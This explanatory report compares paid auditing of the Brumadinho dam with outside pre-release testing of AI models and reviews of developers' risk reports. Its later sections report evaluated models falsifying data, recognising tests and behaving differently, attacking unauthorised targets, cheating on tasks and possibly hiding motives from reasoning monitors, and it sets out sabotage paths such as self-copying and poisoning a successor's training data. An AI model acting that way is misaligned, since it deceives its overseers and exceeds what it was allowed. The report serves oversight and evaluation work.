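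TÜV SÜD staff emails count against the innocent explanation. One employee, Vinicius Wedekin, wondered what TÜV SÜD would gain from reviewing its own partner's analysis, and how credible the results would be. He asked whether Vale would bring in another company every time a dam did not pass, until it got a result that suited it. In another message, staff described Vale as ready to use one of TÜV SÜD's other contracts as "black mail". Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that people suing TÜV SÜD also cite messages from May 2018 in which employees worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify some of its structures.

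In the same month, TÜV SÜD asked Vale for material to support its signature. According to an inquiry that Vale later commissioned, TÜV SÜD wanted promises of future safety improvements, which did not make the dam any safer at the time. TÜV SÜD attached 17 safety recommendations to its approval and later complained that Vale had failed to carry out many of them. The commission replied that an auditor with no power to enforce its recommendations should have withheld the declaration until Vale had acted on them.

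TÜV SÜD described the emails as technical discussion taken out of context, and said that its auditing and consulting departments were independent of each other. It added that firms often do both kinds of work for mining companies because the field is so specialised. This shared-pool problem also arises with consultancies hired by AI companies. A shortage of specialists explains why the same few firms get the work, but it does not explain why one of them should audit a client while also selling it advice. Gerd Poppinga, a former Vale director, told a Senate inquiry that the double role could be a conflict of interest and that there should be rules against it.

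Barbosa took Potamos's objection to the engineer who was signing the declaration, but the declaration sent to the mining agency covered only whether the dam was stable. State prosecutors allege that Potamos, TÜV SÜD and Vale were among those who knew of the dam's critical condition more than a year before it failed. CGU's *Parecer Conjur 377 2022 TUV SUD* (2022), a legal opinion on the case, quotes their indictment.

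### Would a refusal have saved anyone?

Survivors and relatives argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, the authorities would have restricted the site, warned people and evacuated them. TÜV SÜD replied that a refusal would only have closed the dam and triggered extra safety measures. It said that Vale alone was responsible for declaring an emergency, and that if a collapse had been imminent, no engineering work could have prevented it.

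A refusal to certify the dam would have alerted the mining agency, and that could have mattered. Closing the dam would have changed little by itself, because Vale had already stopped using it. On 11 June 2018, two days before TÜV SÜD signed the first declaration, a problem arose while contractors were installing deep drains in the dam, and it took three days to bring under control. Neither Vale nor TÜV SÜD told the agency, which later said that the incident deserved its highest severity rating. TÜV SÜD maintains that the incident did no lasting damage to the dam.

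TÜV SÜD also points out that Brazilian officials inspected the dam two months before it collapsed and raised no safety concerns, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). But their inspection is weak evidence that the dam was safe if they had not heard about the drains and had a favourable declaration on file.

Vale also used the certificates to reassure investors. It told them that 100% of its dams were certified stable, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022). The SEC accused Vale of manipulating safety audits since 2016 and of knowing for years that the dam did not meet international standards. Vale (2022) denied the allegations. In March 2023 it agreed to pay about $56 million without admitting or denying them (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety*, 2023).

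The certificates also served as a defence inside the company. According to Congresso em Foco's *Brumadinho*, lawyers for Fábio Schvartsman, Vale's president at the time of the collapse, said that the technical departments had told him every dam was stable, and that auditors and international consultants had praised their work. If so, the favourable opinions that Vale paid for misled its own president.

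### Two inquiries that Vale commissioned

After the collapse, Vale's outside lawyers hired four engineers to find the technical causes. In December 2019, their *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the tailings had liquefied. The engineers blamed six factors, including the dam's steep upstream design, ponds that had left weak tailings near the crest, poor internal drainage and heavy rain. They thought that creep, a slow build-up of small internal movements, had combined with the rain to set off the collapse.

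The panel also wrote that the dam had shown "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure", and that Vale's monitoring systems had detected no significant movement. This helps Vale against the charge that it ignored warnings, but the panel was describing what instruments and cameras could detect, and a dam can look sound when its calculated safety margin is very small. The mining agency had already found that Vale withheld information that could have prevented the disaster, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020).

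A later simulation study contradicted the panel's account of the trigger. It found that the effects of creep were too small to matter and the rain was insufficient, so another event must have triggered the collapse, Por Dentro de Minas reports. According to J1 Diário, the simulations suggested that the trigger was drilling in the dam, and the simulated pattern of collapse matched the video footage. Both studies found that the tailings liquefied. If drilling was the trigger, the dam's low factor of safety matters even more, because a dam with a comfortable safety margin should survive routine drilling.

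The panel's brief was limited to technical causes, but a separate committee commissioned by Vale examined how the company had obtained the certificate. The committee, as quoted in the CGU's report, found that Vale's engineers and the certifying firms had put obtaining declarations ahead of the dam's safety. They had assumed stronger tailings than they should have, or accepted lower minimum factors of safety, on technically questionable grounds. Consultants had calculated low factors of safety for B1 in 1995 and 2003, yet Vale's engineers gave the company's directors a mostly positive picture and stressed that the dams had certificates. Like the Lewis panel's report on reactors, this commissioned review embarrassed its commissioner, though it came after the disaster.

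### The court cases in 2026

No criminal court had ruled on the merits by December 2026, almost eight years after the collapse. A federal court in Belo Horizonte began hearing evidence on 23 February against Vale, TÜV SÜD and former employees of both, and scheduled 76 sessions up to May 2027. The individual defendants deny the charges, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Brasilien* (2026). Schvartsman had got the case against him stopped, but the Superior Court of Justice reinstated it by majority vote in June, finding enough evidence for it to proceed. He is charged with aggravated homicide and environmental crimes.

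Two Brazilian towns and 1,456 relatives and survivors are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million in Munich, where the company is based. The court is applying Brazilian law. On 2 December it began questioning the engineers involved, starting with Marlísio Cecílio, one of the two responsible for the dam's stability analysis. The court is expected to rule in 2027. The German parent company says the dam was stable when its subsidiary signed the declarations, the parent had no part in issuing them, and nobody has conclusively shown that they caused the collapse. A separate criminal case in Germany is moving so slowly that it may run out of time.

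The CGU commission rejected the parent group's claim that it was removed from the decision, because emails showed that the Brazilian engineers consulted a manager in Germany before making it. The commission proposed fining the Brazilian subsidiary about 364,000 reais, or 1% of its 2019 revenue, and a German company in the group 22.4 million reais. TÜV SÜD asked for reconsideration, and CGU's *Nota Tecnica 2449 2024 pedido reconsideracao TUV SUD* (2024) restates the findings against both companies. Brazilian courts have also barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new stability reports in the country.

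### What the new rules changed

In 2019, Brazil's mining agency set a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for the undrained condition, so an auditor can no longer choose 1.05, as TÜV SÜD did. In September 2020, Law 14.066 banned upstream tailings dams, the most dangerous design, ordered owners to decommission the existing ones and raised the maximum fine to 1 billion reais.

The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020, is a voluntary standard that the mining industry's international council drew up with the UN Environment Programme and a network of investors. It requires the owner of a dam whose failure could kill many people to appoint an independent review board, whose members certify in writing that they follow best practice in avoiding conflicts of interest. A contractor may not carry out two full safety reviews of the same dam in a row, which makes it harder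 to reward a lenient firm with repeat work.

But Brazil's rules and the global standard both let the owner choose and pay the reviewer. Under the standard, the owner appoints the board, which reports to one of the owner's executives. In Brazil, owners must submit stability declarations twice a year, and they still hire the specialist firms that sign them.

A fixed minimum also leaves room for opinion shopping, because engineers still have to estimate the strength of the tailings, and an owner can look for an engineer with generous assumptions. An auditor who assumed that B1's tailings were 19% stronger than TÜV SÜD did would have raised the safety factor from 1.09 to 1.3 and passed the dam under the new rule. Earlier audits had already produced higher factors than TÜV SÜD's. To prevent opinion shopping, the mining agency would have to pick the auditor itself and charge the owner, or at least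 see the results of every firm the owner had consulted.

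## Outside tests of AI models before release

Vale needed an auditor's signature to keep a dam in operation, but an AI developer can release a new model without anyone's signature. No law required outside testing as of September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. The developer decides whether outsiders test a model, who they are, what they can see and how long they have.

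Outside organisations called evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a virus, and whether it misbehaves, for instance by deceiving its users.

### How a developer arranges a test

In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra and could not rule out that the model could attack well-defended computer systems with little human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking skills before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after concluding that it had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework.

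An outside test normally begins with an invitation and a confidentiality agreement. The developer then lets the evaluator send prompts to an unfinished version of the model over the internet. What the evaluator can learn depends heavily on which version the developer offers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block requests the model might still answer. An evaluator who gets the version meant for the public can check these safeguards but learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

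For this reason, SecureBio, a US nonprofit that studies biological risks, also asks for versions without safeguards. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model before Astra, OpenAI switched off the filters and supplied a "railfree" variant that did not refuse requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

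The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, which may then change the model or its safeguards. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card, a long document that describes its tests and safeguards and usually gives each evaluator a few paragraphs. Some evaluators also publish their own reports. SecureBio's published principles let developers read a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but give them no right to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio says it publishes separately "to avoid our findings being taken out of context".

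### Who does the tests and who pays for them

Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Four of them feature prominently in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, and Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking ability. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its behaviour.

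The US government also tested Astra. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an online commentary, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not asked for any changes. The commentary's author doubts that the government's testers understood what they were looking at.

British taxpayers fund AISI. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some tests and takes no money for others. It discloses which tests companies paid for and refuses any payment that depends on the results. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium, to develop biological tests over three years. It already had a similar award from the US government. This public funding should make it less dependent on any one developer.

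METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, takes no fees from developers but gets some of the computing it uses on their models for free. Access can tie an evaluator to a developer more strongly than a fee, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". However, a developer has less reason than Vale had to shop for a favourable opinion, because an evaluator's disapproval does not stop a release.

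### Four days with Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received "4 business days (6 calendar days)", according to the disclosure NPR quotes. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The public knows about the shortfall only because SecureBio had adopted AEF-1, which calls for evaluators to publish their working conditions.

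Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and that he expected this to get worse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Apollo and AISI access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

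| Model | Evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo and AISI | less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 business days | NPR |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | 3 days, 2 of them with high-volume access | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November 2026 | SecureBio |

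The longer test in the last row left time to report a problem and test the repair. SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings after four days, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help disguise genetic sequences from the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request, and SecureBio received updated versions a week before its final report. OpenAI released the model four days after that report. The whole process took about 15 business days, still fewer than the standard recommends.

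### What a short test can show

Even a short test can show that a model is able to break into a phone, if the evaluator sees it do so. It is much harder to show that a model cannot or will not do something.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An evaluator who had time for only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. With 500 runs, the chance would still have been 43%.

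Apollo completed 10,000 runs in its three days, enough to find the behaviour, but it had less chance to work out why the rate was so low. GPT-5.6 Sol, by comparison, had falsified the data in 36 of 100 runs. Astra may have been more honest, or it may have behaved well because it suspected a test, in which case it might behave differently with real users. In about half of all samples at its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

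Short tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place. But OpenAI's own experts had the model attack a widely used browser, with up to 64 copies working in parallel. After 29 hours it broke into a version that, as the experts later found, lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Irregular does not give its time limits, so a lack of time may not explain the difference. Still, anyone relying on the outside test alone would have rated the model less dangerous than OpenAI did.

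SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could trick GPT-5.5 into ignoring its safeguards, and said it was therefore uncertain whether the safeguards would hold up against a determined user.

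The type of access also limits what evaluators can learn. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which makes measurements less noisy. With white-box access, evaluators can study the model's internal workings in full and retrain it, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Most evaluators get black-box access, which doesn't always include the model's reasoning. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

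### The developers' case for limits

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest account of developers' reasons for restricting access. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The paper recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting trade secrets such as training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Evaluators must also show that they can secure what they receive, since a leaked model without safeguards could help criminals. The Forum adds that thorough tests take time and computing power, that few outsiders are qualified, and that results are hard to compare without technical standards.

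These are good reasons to be careful about which evaluators to admit and what to show them, but they do little to explain a four-day limit. If a developer already trusts an evaluator with a model that has no safeguards, 16 more days of prompting it adds fairly little to the risk of a leak. The Forum itself says reviews of a developer's safety reasoning work best with "sufficient time for thorough analysis".

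Charnock and colleagues note on the developers' behalf that longer tests tie up staff and could interfere with release schedules, though the Forum itself does not use release dates as an argument. A delay can be expensive when competitors release new models every few weeks. But the developer sets the release date and could do so after planning the test. Charnock and colleagues think that practices from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, logs of who opened which files and a dedicated contact person, would deal with most of the other objections.

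### What survived in the system card

System cards often leave out details that readers need to judge a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' reports against a list of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19 and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23.

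For GPT-6 Astra, readers can compare OpenAI's summaries with what the evaluators published themselves.

| Evaluator | What the evaluator published | In OpenAI's system card? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol 34 | Yes |
| Irregular | No successful attacks on fully hardened targets | Yes |
| Irregular | The cost comparison assumes equal prices for both models | Yes |
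| Irregular | The browser attack worked with a key defence, the content sandbox, switched off | No |
| Irregular | Skill at evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52% | Only the 52% |
| Irregular | Offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems" | No |
| SecureBio | Four business days instead of the agreed five, and a reduced scope | No |
| AISI | Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models | No |

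OpenAI copied Irregular's main figures accurately and kept two important caveats. Not all of its omissions favour the company. OpenAI left out that the sandbox was disabled, which made the model look more dangerous than Irregular's result justified, since an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. It also left out the comparison for evasion, and so hid the one area in which the model had hardly improved. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular says how many days the test took or who paid for it.

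In its account of SecureBio's work, OpenAI kept a caveat that one of the model's most worrying answers might not work in practice. It gave no dates or number of days for SecureBio's testing, although it did for Apollo's. It also reported that Astra had scored 83% on six tasks from a SecureBio benchmark, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had earlier scored Sol at 82% on the same benchmark. Comparing the two models on the same tasks was fair, but OpenAI did not explain how the six were chosen, and a different selection might have shown a much smaller improvement.

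The omission about AISI's work matters most. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities and slipping malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI published these results and AISI's warning that Astra may have known the exercises were simulated. It also published the reassuring result that Astra never sabotaged the research in an older set of tests, where a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes those tests.

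However, the card does not compare Astra with earlier models on the hacking exercises. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported in its own account that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's overview at the front of the card gives the opposite impression. Based on its own tests, the company calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope", and it does not name AISI or any of the other three evaluators. AISI may have finished the comparison only after the card came out. But OpenAI revised the card several times in September, and its list of changes up to the 29th does not mention AISI's result.

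As with the Reactor Safety Study, anyone who read only the summary of the Astra card would have missed the most important criticism. The card did at least include most of it further on, and AISI was free to publish the rest.

### What METR redacted from its GPT-5 report

An evaluator's own report is a better check if the developer has no say over it. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and received more information than usual. It could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about things METR could not test itself, such as how the company had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to its other reports.

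Lucas Sato of METR later said the published version left out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

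METR's openness about the arrangement makes this easier to believe, but redacting the checklist is awkward because METR relied on OpenAI's answers where it had no evidence of its own. Without the exact wording, readers cannot tell a firm assurance from a carefully hedged one. Evaluators may have to accept limits on what they can publish in order to see more. Apollo Research also tested GPT-5, and its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives a longer account than the system card had room for. It reports that the model falsified measurements sent to auditors and broke explicit promises, though it was deceptive less often than o3.

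### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI took a different approach to outside criticism when it released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The models have open weights, so anyone can download them, remove their safeguards and retrain them, and OpenAI cannot take them back. To estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, OpenAI retrained it before the release to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even the retrained model fell short of the "High" risk level in its framework.

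OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and questioned its authors for an hour, but did not test the model. In the model card, OpenAI reported that the reviewers had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It listed the urgent recommendations it had rejected and gave its reasons.

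One of these was to drop ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, because as many as a third of its questions might contain errors. OpenAI replied that it had corrected the errors it found and that the test still added useful coverage. Both the recommendation and the reply are public, so readers can judge them. By contrast, the public learned only from a later inquiry which criticisms the Reactor Safety Study's team had ignored.

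At the reviewers' request, OpenAI created a new test with laboratory procedures that the model could not have seen on the internet. OpenAI was still using the test a year later for GPT-6 Astra, but that model scored so well that OpenAI was considering retiring the test.

The arrangement has weaknesses as a way to publish dissent. OpenAI wrote both the criticisms and the replies, and it did not say which reviewer had made which recommendation. It also appears from the figures to have acted on only 2 of the 10 less urgent recommendations, and it did not describe the 8 it turned down. METR partly made up for this in October 2025 by publishing its own account of what it had recommended and how OpenAI had responded. Readers would not have had this second source if a confidentiality agreement had kept METR silent.

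### Who paid for FrontierMath

Outside tests can also mislead when an evaluator does not disclose who paid for them. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Such a benchmark is useful only if models have not seen the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the work.

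It emerged in January 2025 that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder, and said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems.

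Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was not the version OpenAI had announced, and Epoch used less computing power and a different selection of problems. The harm was to trust, because people had assumed the benchmark was independent when they first read about the 25% score.

As a remedy, Epoch withheld some problems or their solutions from OpenAI, including 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on Tier 4. If that figure covers all 48 problems, Astra failed only about one, so it must have solved at least 19 of the 20 withheld problems.

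## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An AI developer's system card mostly lists what the developer and its evaluators found when they tested a model. In a risk report, the developer reasons about how likely its models are to help cause a catastrophe, based on those tests and what it knows about its own training methods and security. Readers have to judge the reasoning as well as the results, but the developer keeps much of the evidence private. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has therefore invited METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, to read the evidence and publish an opinion.

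Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025 with two reviews, one by two of its employees and one by METR.

### The pilot report of October 2025

The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and dealt only with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen, such as a model undermining AI safety research, poisoning its successor's training data, or copying itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic's three general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and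 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

Much of the evidence for the last claim came from tests of the model's behaviour, which mean little if the model can recognise a test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals before anyone tests it, and that the tests expose such goals nine times in ten. A clean result lowers the chance to

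(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

If the model usually recognises the tests, so that they expose dangerous goals only one time in ten, the same clean result lowers the chance that it has such goals only to 4.5%.

METR's main objection in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was that a model could learn in training to recognise tests and hide its motives without ever stating this in its written reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

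METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and some of the company's test data. Anthropic also answered an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review.

Developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but if they penalise it in training for writing down bad intentions, it may just learn not to write them down. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best evidence from the first review that an outsider with access can correct a developer's account of its own model.

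Anthropic redacted little and marked each redaction. METR thought the redactions were reasonable because they protected trade secrets or information that could help someone misuse a model. METR asked Anthropic to summarise publicly how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4, and Anthropic added some detail.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, METR published a review with three significant and nine minor issues. The published review gives the earlier totals but not the objections METR withdrew, so readers cannot see many of the problems in Anthropic's draft.

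### The review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026

Anthropic wrote its next sabotage report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major disagreements with the company about the evidence. Its reviewers expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the tests as artificial. In their own work, they had also seen the model cheat in more than 10% of its runs on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, although METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous.

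METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably detect dangerous new abilities.

METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but METR had it only because the review came after the release. A developer cannot use this kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model, and it does not exist for models that a company uses only internally.

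Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety, but let METR read them. METR found the redactions acceptable and said they had little influence on its conclusions, though it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of the passages.

METR kept a better record of its disagreements this time. Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then reviewed both versions. It advised readers to use its review of the first version, and listed the two significant and six minor issues it had dropped from its review of the second. METR also disclosed when Anthropic had answered an objection in private, so readers could at least tell that there had been one.

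The nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact METR's review or block its publication. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none had appeared. In the end, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

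### The survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review covered only the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026. If AI models could do the work of AI researchers, they might improve their successors so quickly that dangerous abilities appeared before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and treated this as an early indicator for other fields. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

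Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible, according to the Opus 4.6 system card, which METR quotes. Anthropic contacted the five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

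In correspondence with Anthropic, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to no. It could correct this only because it later asked about the follow-up.

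### What "none of 16" can show

Suppose the 16 were a random sample of the employees who knew the model well, and that a share p of that whole group would have said yes. The chance that nobody in the sample says yes is

(1 − p)¹⁶

This falls to 5% when p is about 17%. So even if every answer was sincere, the survey could not rule out with 95% confidence that one employee in six thought the model met the threshold. The next table gives this upper bound for other ways of counting.

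| How to count the answers | Yes answers | 95% upper bound on the share who would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported them | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Treating the missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Using everyone's first answer | 5 of 16 | 55% |

The miscount matters little unless the missing answer was a yes. It matters much more whether one trusts the first answers or the ones people gave after Anthropic contacted them.

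These percentages also describe opinions among the staff, not the chance that the model could do the job. The lowest probability the employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have obtained the same result and could have reported it the same way. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called this a significant issue and suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

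With about 300 answers and not one yes, the upper bound would fall to 1%, but a larger sample would not correct a question that steers people towards one answer. Anthropic had named the survey after "ASL 4", the next safety level in its policy, and told employees at the start that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". If wording like this led half of the people who would have said yes to say no, the true upper bound would be 34% instead of 17%, and with 300 answers it would be 2% instead of 1%.

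The follow-up could also bias the count in only one direction. Anthropic wrote to the employees whose answers implied a higher risk and could find out whether they had misread the question, but it did not find out whether any of the other 11 had. METR rated both this problem and the survey's wording as minor. It had seen summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

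Even without pressure, people may misjudge how AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR especially doubted that employees could estimate the limits of a model they had hardly used.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. A citation saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic, or only that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, would therefore be accurate but incomplete.

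The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research but not dangerously fast progress, which could still happen if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. This objection became more important later in the year.

### What happened to the objections

The system card included the five employees' first answers, but Anthropic left them out of the passage in its sabotage report that METR criticised in March. That passage said that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher, which METR said "somewhat overstates the results". This objection is not on the list of those that METR dropped after Anthropic's revision. On 27 April, more than six weeks after METR published its criticism, Anthropic's broader Risk Report still said that none of the participants believed the model could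 become such a replacement.

METR's own summaries also left things out. When METR (2026) announced the March review on its website, it reproduced an executive summary that does not mention the survey. In May it again wrote two reviews, one of the existing Risk Report and one of the version it expected Anthropic to publish. In the second, METR reported no issues with the presentation of the evidence, because Anthropic had agreed to make clear that one person had not directly answered. The miscount appears only in a footnote and an appendix, so someone who cites only the second review can truthfully say that METR reported no issues on this point, although METR recommends the original review.

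When METR's May review appeared, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the review nor Anthropic's report covered.

That month METR also published its own risk report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR wrote the argument itself, so no company decided which claims METR would consider. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had not redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

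### The August report and the Trust's power

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

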